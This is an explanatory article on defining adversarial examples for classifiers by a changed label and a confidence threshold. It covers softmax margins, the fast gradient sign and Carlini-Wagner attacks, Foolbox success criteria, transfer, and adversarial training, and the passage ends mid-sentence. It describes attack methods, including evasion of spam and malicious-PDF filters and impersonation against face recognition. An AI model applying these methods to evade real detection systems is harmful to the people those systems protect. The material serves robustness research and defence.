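# Adversarial perturbations of text: the definition by changed label and confidence threshold

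## Classifiers, confidence and the original definition for images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. A person would give the changed email or photograph the same label as before, but the classifier gives it a different one. These perturbations matter for security because spammers and malware writers have a reason to look for them. They also matter for machine learning more broadly because they cause errors even in classifiers that score very well on ordinary test data.

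A stricter version of the definition counts a change only if the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least some threshold, such as 0.9. The threshold is a matter of choice, and most papers don't set one. The idea took its present form in work on images, and the definition for text is adapted from that work. Both versions need some care with text, because nobody can add a little noise to a word as they easily can to an image.

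### From scores to a label

A classifier turns an input x into a label in three steps. It first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₖ for k classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. The classifier then outputs the class with the highest probability as its label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes image classifiers this way, and the same description fits text classifiers.

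Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 3, 1 and 0:

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| fox | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The classifier gives the label "cat" with a confidence of 0.844. Confidence here means only the probability that the classifier computes. The share of pictures with this score that really show cats may differ from 84% and has to be measured.

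Softmax gives larger logits larger probabilities, so the predicted label is always the class with the largest logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The predicted label can have a low probability. With three classes, anything above one third may be enough, and with a thousand, the most probable class may have only a few per cent.

### Small changes to an image

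To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture with h rows and w columns of pixels is a vector of h × w intensities between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and colour triples the length. This makes a "small change" easy to write down: take a vector δ of the same length, add it to the image, and check that its size stays within a limit r. With y for the correct label of x, the usual definition for images has three conditions:

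- x′ = x + δ, with every entry of x′ still between 0 and 1;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ r;
- the classifier gives x the label y and gives x′ some other label.

The vector δ is the perturbation, and the changed image x′ is the adversarial example. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a paper on how far to trust robustness tests, still states the problem in nearly the same terms. The conditions don't specify how probable the wrong label must be.

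The classifier must label the unperturbed input x correctly. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, a search for the easiest wrong class needs no change at all for the other 20% of inputs. Counting those inputs as adversarial examples would mix ordinary errors with errors caused by perturbation.

The size ‖δ‖ depends on the norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ between x and x′. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The three norms can rank the same two changes differently. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, turning one black pixel white has size 1 under all three norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 has size 784 under L0, 0.28 under L2 and 0.01 under L∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that no measure matches human perception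 perfectly, and they use these three largely because most earlier work had used one of them.

An untargeted change only has to move the label away from y, while a targeted change has to produce a particular wrong class t that the attacker picked in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In a two-class problem such as spam filtering, the two are the same (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*). With more classes, some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. Security researchers sometimes use other names. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, calls untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted ones "error-specific".

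### The papers of 2013 and 2014

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an expectation that seemed safe: a network that recognises a picture should also give a high probability to the correct class for any picture extremely close to it. To test this they looked for the closest image that the classifier puts in a chosen wrong class t:

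minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to: the label of x + δ is t, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised c‖δ‖ plus the classifier's loss for class t, which falls as the probability of t rises. The constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss, and they searched over c for a small perturbation that still produced the label t. They used L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, in a version that keeps each pixel within its range.

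The method found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every sample tested, on every network studied. One figure pairs pictures that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly with altered copies that it labelled "ostrich". For a small handwritten-digit network with a test error of 1.54%, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise had far less effect, causing errors on only 4.3% of those images even when it was more than four times as large.

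The expectation was about the probability of the correct class, but the optimisation problem constrains only the label. An exact solution would lie at the boundary between two classes, with t barely more probable than the other, because making t any more probable would require a larger perturbation.

Minimal perturbations also transferred poorly between classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, then tested the second network on examples built against the first. Its error rate was 5.9%. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, it rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. They did not report confidences for the enlarged examples, but *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) later found that examples one classifier gets wrong with high confidence are more likely to fool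 another, though they need larger changes.

A parallel line of work aimed for high confidence from the start. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradients to find inputs that evade a classifier. *Wild Patterns* gives the later many-class form of the method, which maximises the classifier's confidence in a wrong class within a fixed L2 distance. The field therefore had two problems from early on, finding the smallest change that flips the label and finding the worst error within a fixed limit. The second is much closer to a definition with a confidence threshold, although it doesn't set one.

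*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known image in the subject. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a perturbation of L∞ size 0.007, invisible to the eye, changed the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The classifier labelled an image of the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would admit the gibbon label but exclude both the nematode label and the original, correct panda label.

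Their explanation starts from a linear score w·x, where w is a vector of weights. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel may move by more than r, the change is largest when every pixel moves by exactly r in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the score then grows by r × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With r = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 pixels, the score moves by 10, which would swamp the gap of 2 between "cat" and "dog" in the example above. More pixels mean a larger shift, though no single pixel moves any further. For a neural network, which is not linear, they used the gradient of the training loss J in place of the weights:

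δ = r · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the 2013 method needed an optimisation for each. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples occur in rare, scattered pockets, but Goodfellow and colleagues found broad, continuous regions of error when they steadily increased r along one direction.

They reported average confidence next to error rates, which later papers often did not:

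| Classifier | Images | Limit r (L∞) | Error rate on changed images | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network trained on adversarial examples | digits | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
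| Radial basis function (RBF) network | digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout networks are ordinary neural networks of the period. Training on adversarial examples made their errors much rarer, but the remaining errors still had high confidence. The RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, was wrong on more than half the changed images, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. The network presumably scored each digit separately, because a softmax over ten digits always gives the top digit a probability of at least 0.1. With an average of 1.2%, at most one error in 75 could have a confidence of 0.9 or more. More than half the changed images therefore count as adversarial if only a changed label is required, but almost none do if the definition also requires a confidence of 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks naturally immune,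 in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong, but added that such networks generalise poorly.

More than a decade of work on images followed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks defeated over 50 published defences. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's move to language models, still describes robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as largely unsolved.

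### The definition in four parts

The full definition, in a form that fits images and strings alike, has four conditions. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example for x, with correct label y and confidence threshold τ, if:

1. x′ is a permitted change of x: d(x, x′) ≤ r for some measure of distance d, and x′ passes any other constraint in force.
2. The label changes: the classifier gives x the label y and gives x′ a different label t.
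3. The new label has probability at least τ: pₜ(x′) ≥ τ.
4. The correct label of x′ is still y.

For images, d is a norm of δ, and for strings it is usually some count of edits. If a permitted change to the cat photograph moves the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 1.2, 0), the label becomes "dog" with a probability of 0.47. The changed photograph is an adversarial example if the definition requires only a changed label, but not if it also sets a confidence threshold of τ = 0.9. A change that moves the logits to (0, 4, 0.5) gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and satisfies both definitions, provided the picture still shows a cat.

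Most papers leave out the probability threshold. The 2013 minimisation problem has none. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, require only a very slight modification that is meant to cause a misclassification. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) also omits the limit on size and counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Other papers mention confidence in the prose but leave it out of the mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues write of incorrect answers "with high confidence" without specifying a level. Zhang and colleagues do much the same in their survey of attacks on text, where the formula requires only that the label differ from y.

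Many papers also assume, without saying so, that the correct label stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues remark that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows, and they rely on this without checking it. That seems reasonable for a change of 0.007 per pixel. The assumption is less safe for language. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that the correct answer for a changed sentence is often unavailable or ambiguous, so researchers limit the size of the change and assume that the label stays the same. In one of its examples, a film-review snippet praises an actor's "best screen work". An attack inserted two words, one of them "cheesy", and the classifier switched to the opposite class with a probability of 0.66. Henderson and colleagues thought the meaning might really have shifted, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

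## What the probability threshold requires

The exact meaning of the condition pₜ(x′) ≥ τ depends on who adds it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, remarked that researchers have no standard definition of "adversarial example". He preferred OpenAI's broad definition of 2017, which also covers attacks that fail, because if only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Under the broad definition, a confidence threshold tests whether an attack succeeded. Software for running attacks has to specify this test in code, and the Python library Foolbox offers several versions.

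### Success criteria in Foolbox

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, treat the success criterion as a separate component of an attack, alongside the model, the distance measure and the search algorithm. The default criterion is any misclassification. Users can replace it, and Rauber and colleagues ask them to state which one they used when they publish results. The documentation of Foolbox defines four criteria that show the main choices:

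- Misclassification: the most probable class is not the original class.
- OriginalClassProbability: the probability of the original class is below a value p.
- ConfidentMisclassification: some class other than the original has probability at least p.
- TargetClassProbability: one chosen class has probability above p.

The table applies them to four possible outputs for an altered photograph of a cat, with "dog" as the chosen target.

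| Probabilities (cat / dog / fox) | Any misclassification | Cat below 0.5 | Any other class at least 0.9 | Dog above 0.4 | Dog above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.10 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.02 / 0.95 / 0.03 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the classifier still gives the label "cat", yet the attack succeeds under two of the criteria. The documentation includes a warning for both. A target threshold below 0.5 does not guarantee a changed label, because another class can have a higher probability than the target. Above 0.5 this cannot happen, because the probabilities sum to 1. The same reasoning applies to ConfidentMisclassification, although the documentation has no such warning for it.

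A low probability for the original class guarantees a changed label only if the limit is about 1/K or lower, where K is the number of classes, because the top class can have any probability above 1/K. The limit is about one third with three classes and 0.001 with 1,000. The documentation recommends combining either of these criteria with a test of the label. The definition with four conditions already does this, since it requires a changed label separately from the threshold. That separate requirement is redundant for x′ at τ = 0.9 but would matter at τ = 0.3.

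### From a probability to a margin

A threshold on probability is also a demand on the logits. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum that they share:

pₜ / p_y = exp(zₜ − z_y)

Suppose the wrong class t has probability at least τ. All the other classes together, including the correct class y, then have at most 1 − τ. The ratio on the left is therefore at least τ/(1 − τ), and taking logarithms gives

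zₜ − z_y ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.9, the margin of t over y, zₜ − z_y, must be at least ln 9, or about 2.20. The same bound holds for the margin of t over any other class.

With two classes, a margin of 2.20 is also enough. With more classes it may not be, because many weak rivals can add up. If t leads each of the other K − 1 classes by at least m, then

pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m)),

and this is at least τ whenever m ≥ ln((K − 1) · τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9 the guarantee needs a margin of ln(9(K − 1)) over every other class. No smaller margin would do in general, since the bound is exact when all the rivals are tied.

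| Threshold τ | Margin over the correct class that τ requires | Margin over every class that guarantees τ, 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 6.79 | 11.50 |

The gap between the required and the guaranteed margin can be large. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a class that leads 999 tied rivals by 2.20 has a probability of less than 1%. Real outputs usually fall between the extremes, with a few close rivals and hundreds of classes that contribute almost nothing.

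For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the logit for "dog" is 2 below the logit for "cat". Changing the label to "dog" takes a shift of just over 2 in the difference between these logits, and raising the probability of "dog" to 0.9 takes a shift of at least 4.20. If the shift grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, as it does for a linear score, the perturbation must be at least 2.1 times as large to reach 0.9 as to change the label.

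Although neural networks are not linear, their logits change roughly in proportion to the distance moved when that distance is short. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It barely changes near the original image, climbs steeply around the boundary between the classes, and flattens as it approaches 1.

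### The margin κ and transfer to other models

Carlini and Wagner put a margin directly into their attack. Besides keeping the perturbation small, their search minimises

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ , −κ ).

The inner difference is negative once the target t has the largest logit, and it falls further as the margin between t's logit and the next largest grows. When the margin reaches κ, the function stops falling, so the search gains nothing from making t more probable. With κ = 0, the search stops once the label changes to t. With ten classes, an example that reaches a margin of κ = 4.39 is certain to meet the probability threshold τ = 0.9.

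"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also tested an attack based on the probability instead of the logits. One of its seven candidate functions was max(0.5 − pₜ, 0), which penalises any target probability under 0.5. With one method of keeping pixels in range, this function found an adversarial example in 55% of cases for a random target and in 24% for the hardest target, while the version based on logits succeeded every time. The difference arises because the probability is an S-shaped function of the logits. Near the original image, pₜ barely responds to a change, so the search needs an average weight of about a million on this term to move at all. Near the boundary, the same weight makes the term far outweigh the penalty on the perturbation's size. An attack therefore works better on the logits, even when the definition sets its threshold on the probability.

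Carlini and Wagner wanted κ above zero so that adversarial examples would transfer between classifiers. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can build examples against a substitute and hope that the real one will also misclassify them. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of test as Szegedy and colleagues, with two classifiers of digits trained on separate halves of the data. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. They repeated the test on a network protected by defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. Transfer to that network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

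A threshold of 0.9 covers only about the first fifth of the range up to the plateau. With ten classes, κ = 4.39 guarantees that the wrong class has a probability of at least 0.9, and κ = 20 guarantees at least 0.99999998. An example that just meets τ = 0.9 is therefore more likely to transfer than one at the boundary, but the threshold does not guarantee transfer.

*TREND* (2020) found that raising the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but enlarged the perturbations under both the L2 and L∞ norms.

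In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested 36,000 adversarial examples on the commercial image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. A large κ often failed to improve transfer, and the gap between the top probabilities predicted transfer better than the gap between the logits. The Carlini and Wagner attack transferred worse than most of the others, including the much simpler fast gradient sign method. Transfer is probably easier between two digit networks with the same design and similar training data, so their near-perfect transfer should not be expected on a system whose design and training data the attacker does not know.

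Confident misclassification seems to help adversarial images still work after they are altered on the way to the classifier. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compared examples that still worked after passing through a social network with those that did not. Those that still worked had an average correct-class probability below 6.5% on every model tested, so most of the probability was on wrong classes.

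### Saturation near 1

Softmax never gives a class a probability of 1 in exact arithmetic, but a computer can round the top probability to 1 because its numbers have limited precision. With two classes and ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this happens at a logit margin of about 17. Increasing the margin further doesn't change the computed confidence.

In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) produced three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. An image classifier labelled all three "radio" with confidence 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine photograph in the validation set was about 52. A probability threshold cannot distinguish between the three altered images, however high it is set.

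They also produced the opposite effect, with an attack that raises two wrong classes together. An apple photograph became "radio" with a confidence of 0.75, then 0.71, then 0.57, as the search continued:

| Confidence in "radio" | Largest logit | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 39 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.71 | 190 | 189 | 10 |
| 0.57 | 523 | 522 | 14 |

All three images fail a threshold of 0.9 because the two leading classes share the probability, but their logits are far more extreme than those of most images that pass. When Ozbulak and colleagues tested examples of this kind on a second network, the confidence stayed around 0.6 while the rate of transfer kept rising. They concluded that softmax confidence is a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength. Mao and colleagues favoured probabilities over logits as a guide to transfer, but they did not deliberately push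 their examples to such extremes, which may explain the disagreement.

Saturation can also make a classifier look robust. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature of 100 during training and drops the division afterwards. In Carlini and Wagner's test, this raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Nearly every output then had one probability close to 1 and the rest rounded to 0. The gradients also rounded to 0, so older attacks had no direction to follow and failed. The attack on the logits still found adversarial examples for every image. A threshold of 0.9 excludes very little on such a network, because almost any label it gives, right or wrong, has a probability near 1.

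### Maximum confidence within a limit

A different argument for confident examples comes from Biggio and colleagues, who were thinking of a defender who responds. Their classifier has two classes, legitimate and malicious. It computes a single score g(x) and calls an input malicious if the score is 0 or more. An attacker needs only to bring the score slightly below 0, but the defender can undo that by moving the cut-off a little. They therefore advised the attacker to push the score as low as possible within a limit on the change:

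minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The search takes small steps along the gradient. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the search moves the point back to the region's edge, and it stops when further steps make almost no difference. The distance measure depends on the application. In spam filtering, it could be the number of words changed, which is limited so that the message keeps its meaning. In malicious PDF files, the paper's main example, the attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove it.

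Biggio and colleagues saw a weakness in relying on the score alone, because a classifier's score means little in regions far from all its training examples. Gradient steps can lead the search into such a region, and it may get stuck there before the label changes. They therefore added a second term to the objective, which rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples. The search may then need more changes to reach the same score, but the result has a better chance of evading the real classifier.

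*Evaluating the Evaluators* describes the size of the change and the confidence of the error as competing objectives. Once a definition fixes both r and τ, the question is whether any wrong class reaches probability τ within distance r. A search for maximum confidence tests this directly. A search for the smallest change can give a misleading answer, because it stops at the decision boundary even if a slightly larger, still permitted change would have reached 0.9.

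An attacker has less reason to maximize confidence when the defender can do more than move a cut-off. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that confident adversarial examples tend to produce more abnormal activity inside the network, so a detector catches them more easily than examples that barely change the label. The paper therefore pairs the detector with a rule that rejects uncertain inputs.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, proposed an even simpler detector. It flags any input whose top logit lies far outside the normal range for its class, based on the spread of logits on training images. They could set the limit so that it flagged no genuine image in their training or test sets. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep the logits below that limit and still reach a probability well over 0.9, so the method mainly catches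 attacks that raise the logits more than the probability threshold requires.

### An operator's decision threshold

Biggio's defender moves a decision threshold, which a system's operator sets to determine what the system does with a score. This threshold is easy to confuse with τ, which is part of the definition of an adversarial example.

Suppose a spam filter blocks a message if the probability of "spam" is at least 0.9. A spammer rewords a message and lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.88. The message gets through, so the attack worked for the spammer. But the label has not changed, because "spam" is still more probable than "not spam", at 0.88 to 0.12. The margin of "spam" over "not spam" fell by 1.48, from 3.48 to 1.99. Changing the label would require a fall of 3.48, and giving "not spam" a probability of 0.9 would require 5.67. Of the Foolbox criteria, OriginalClassProbability with p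 = 0.9 fits this case. It doesn't guarantee a changed label, but that doesn't matter here because the operator's rule doesn't depend on the label.

In other systems the attacker has to raise a score above the operator's threshold. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) describes an attack that makes a face recognition system accept one person as another. Amazon's Rekognition service returns a confidence score for such a match, and the recommended threshold for law enforcement is 99. At that setting, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time with 100 queries per identity. As in the definition with τ, a wrong answer counts only if its score is high enough, but the threshold of 99 comes from the deployed system, whereas a researcher chooses τ.

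Raising an operator's threshold can therefore make attacks easier or harder. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested object detectors on images that each contained one person, and varied the confidence at which a detection counts. Attack success rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7 for the detector YOLO11s, and from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4 for GDINO-Tiny. One would expect this of attacks that lower a detection score, since the score has to fall less to drop below a higher threshold. Raising τ, by contrast, can never raise the success rate for a fixed set of changed inputs, because every example that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.7.

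### Confidence in the original label

The threshold applies only to x′. The classifier must label the original input x correctly, but it can do so with any confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, classified with 57.7% confidence, is therefore a valid starting point even if τ = 0.9. For their largest image dataset, Carlini and Wagner selected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly, without setting a minimum confidence. Foolbox's criteria could not set a minimum for the original image, because the function that applies them receives only that image's label and the logits of the changed image.

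The starting confidence still affects how hard an attack is. With two classes, an original at 0.55 needs a shift of 2.40 in the margin for the wrong class to reach 0.9, while an original at 0.9 needs 4.39. A study that kept only confidently classified originals would tend to report lower success rates, even with the same definition of the changed input. To study only reversals from one confident answer to another, a researcher has to state a separate requirement on x.

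### "High probability" across many inputs

The phrase "high probability" has another meaning in work on universal perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single small vector that makes a classifier mislabel natural images "with high probability". This is the probability that adding the vector to a randomly chosen image changes its label, not the classifier's confidence in the new label.

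*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, writes the requirement as two conditions. In the notation used for images above, with s for the desired share of inputs, they are:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ r;
- for a random image x, the label of x + δ differs from the label of x with probability at least s.

A universal perturbation uses the same vector δ for every image. An ordinary perturbation has to work on only one input, so the attacker can fit it to that input. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) calls this the only technical difference between the two, and notes that no natural cut-off for s separates universal perturbations from other perturbations.

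A value of 0.9 for s is unrelated to a value of 0.9 for τ. A universal perturbation might change the label of 90% of images but give the new label a probability of only 0.4 each time, so all of those images would fail τ = 0.9. Another perturbation might change the label of only one image but give the new label a probability of 0.99. A study could set both values and count the share of images on which the same δ produces a wrong label with probability at least τ.

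### The choice of 0.9

Papers that report confidence at all often do so after counting successes by label alone. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), which alters single pixels, computes its success rate from the labels, then averages the probability of the wrong class over the successful attacks. This average does not show how many attacks would pass a threshold. An average of 0.6 could come from attacks that were all at 0.6, or from equal numbers at 0.95 and 0.25.

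Counts of how many attacks pass a given threshold are more informative. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) applied the same kind of attack to a classifier that detects dividing cells in tissue images. In 205 attempts to make normal tissue look like a dividing cell, the attack raised the score above 0.5 in 173 cases but never above 0.95, so its success rate was 84% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.95.

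None of these works uses 0.9 as its criterion. Foolbox's documentation uses 0.99 as an example target probability, and one line of work on text uses 0.7. The 0.9 threshold is best read as an illustration of what "confident" might mean. It is high enough to rule out near-ties, and it corresponds to odds of nine to one for the wrong class against all the others combined.

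## Measuring robustness against confident errors

An operator can set a confidence threshold below which a classifier gives no label and hands the input to a person or a slower check. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, use a simple rule of this kind, which outputs the most probable class if its probability is at least τ and otherwise rejects the input. The operator's threshold is then the same number as the τ in the definition. At τ = 0.9, the system rejects a changed input that gets a wrong label with a probability of 0.6, but outputs the wrong label if its probability is 0.95. For such a system, the changes that meet the thresholded definition are the ones that still cause a wrong answer.

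### The separation property

Wu and colleagues start from a common assumption about data: the natural inputs of each class lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs, and the surfaces of different classes don't meet. A good classifier would be confident near these surfaces and unsure elsewhere, so its confident predictions for different classes would lie well apart. They express this as a property with three numbers. In the notation used here, a classifier has (τ, q, r)-separation if

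Pr[ there are an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r and a class t ≠ y such that pₜ(x′) ≥ τ ] ≤ q,

where x is a randomly drawn input and y its correct label. For at most a fraction q of inputs, in other words, does a permitted change exist that receives a wrong label with probability at least τ. The unaltered x counts as one of the permitted changes, so an ordinary confident mistake also adds to q.

Separation is easy to achieve if the classifier doesn't have to be useful. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every input has q = 0 at τ = 0.9. A value of q therefore means little unless we also know the share of ordinary inputs that the system still answers.

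### From average loss to confident errors

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier more robust. During training, an attack alters the inputs and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. In the form that Wu and colleagues analyse, training minimises the worst loss that a permitted change can cause, averaged over inputs. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

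Let M(x) be the highest loss that any permitted change of x can cause, and suppose that M(x) averages at most ε over all inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose some permitted x′ gives a wrong class a probability of at least τ. Probabilities sum to 1, so p_y(x′) ≤ 1 − τ.
2. The loss at x′ is then at least −ln(1 − τ), and M(x) is at least as large.
3. M(x) is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most ε can reach a level a for at most a fraction ε/a of inputs. If more inputs reached it, they alone would push the average above ε.
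4. Setting a = −ln(1 − τ) gives q ≤ ε / (−ln(1 − τ)).

A similar argument covers errors of any confidence. If the classifier mislabels x′, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, since a higher probability would make it the predicted class. The loss is then at least ln 2, so such errors exist for at most a fraction ε/ln 2 of inputs. With ε = 0.2, the bound is 28.9% for all errors, 8.7% for errors at τ = 0.9, and 4.3% at τ = 0.99.

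Wu and colleagues prove that the bound for all errors can't be improved without further assumptions. It is looser than the bound for confident errors, but this doesn't show that confident errors are about a third as common as errors in general. Suppose an attacker can push 8.7% of a classifier's inputs to a wrong label at exactly 0.9 confidence, while the loss on all other inputs stays near zero. The average worst-case loss is 0.2, and all the errors are confident, so both error rates are 8.7%. With another classifier that has the same average loss, the attacker might push 28.9% of inputs just over the boundary and none any further. Average loss alone is not enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

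The proof also needs the true worst case, averaged over the inputs that the classifier will receive in use. But the gradient search used in practice may miss the worst change, and training averages the loss over the training set. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, notes that adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Wu and colleagues report accuracy as low as 45.8% for one such network against a strong attacker. A loss measured on training images could therefore give a bound that is far too low. Certificates, which exist for some text classifiers, provide a proven limit on the worst case without a search.

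The bound also depends on the choice of loss. With the squared loss (1 − p_y)², the same argument gives q ≤ ε/τ². This bound never falls below ε, however high the threshold, because the squared loss can't exceed 1 even for a completely confident error.

### Tests on an adversarially trained network

Wu and colleagues tested separation on CIFAR-10 with a published adversarially trained network and an ordinarily trained version. For each of 300 test images, they searched within an L∞ limit of 0.03 for a perturbation that produced a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence. The search succeeded for 277 images on the ordinary network and 26 on the adversarially trained one.

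A second experiment tested the rejection rule on 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network labelled correctly. For each image, the researchers searched for the most confident error in each wrong class and kept the most confident of these. The table gives the share of images with an error that the system would still accept.

| Limit r (L∞) | No rejection | Reject below 0.9 | Reject below 0.99 |
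|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

Rejection removed most errors at the small limits, but at 0.03 it removed few unless the threshold was very high. The system also rejected some unaltered images, keeping 87% to 90% of them at a threshold of 0.9 and only 73% to 77% at 0.99. On the ordinary network, rejection removed almost no errors. Even at the smallest limit, the search found errors for 99.3% of images without rejection and for 98.9% with a threshold of 0.99.

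For the same network, limit and threshold, the first experiment found confident errors for fewer than 9% of images and the second for 29.7%. The second used only images that the network labelled correctly, which should make errors rarer, but its search was probably stronger because it tried every wrong class from ten random starting points. Since a search can miss errors, the rate it finds is only a lower bound on the true rate. From the first experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated with 90% statistical confidence that q was at most 18.7%, but that calculation accounts for chance in drawing the images and not for errors the search may have missed.

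They suspected that 0.03 was too large a limit, because a change of that size can also turn an image into something close to random noise. They suggested training the model to give correct labels within a smaller distance, such as 0.01, and to have low confidence beyond it.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) developed a similar method in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Standard adversarial training pushes the classifier towards high confidence in the correct class everywhere within r of the original image. They argue that high confidence can't sensibly extend beyond that region, so attacks often succeed just outside it. Their method trains the classifier to become less confident as the image moves away from the original.

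Half of each training batch stays unaltered. For each image in the other half, an attack looks for the most confident error:

maximise pₖ(x + δ) over all classes k ≠ y and all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r.

The usual training attack minimises p_y instead. That can spread the probability over several wrong classes, in which case a system with a confidence threshold would reject the image.

The classifier next learns from the altered image, but the target is no longer the correct label with probability 1. It is a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all K classes:

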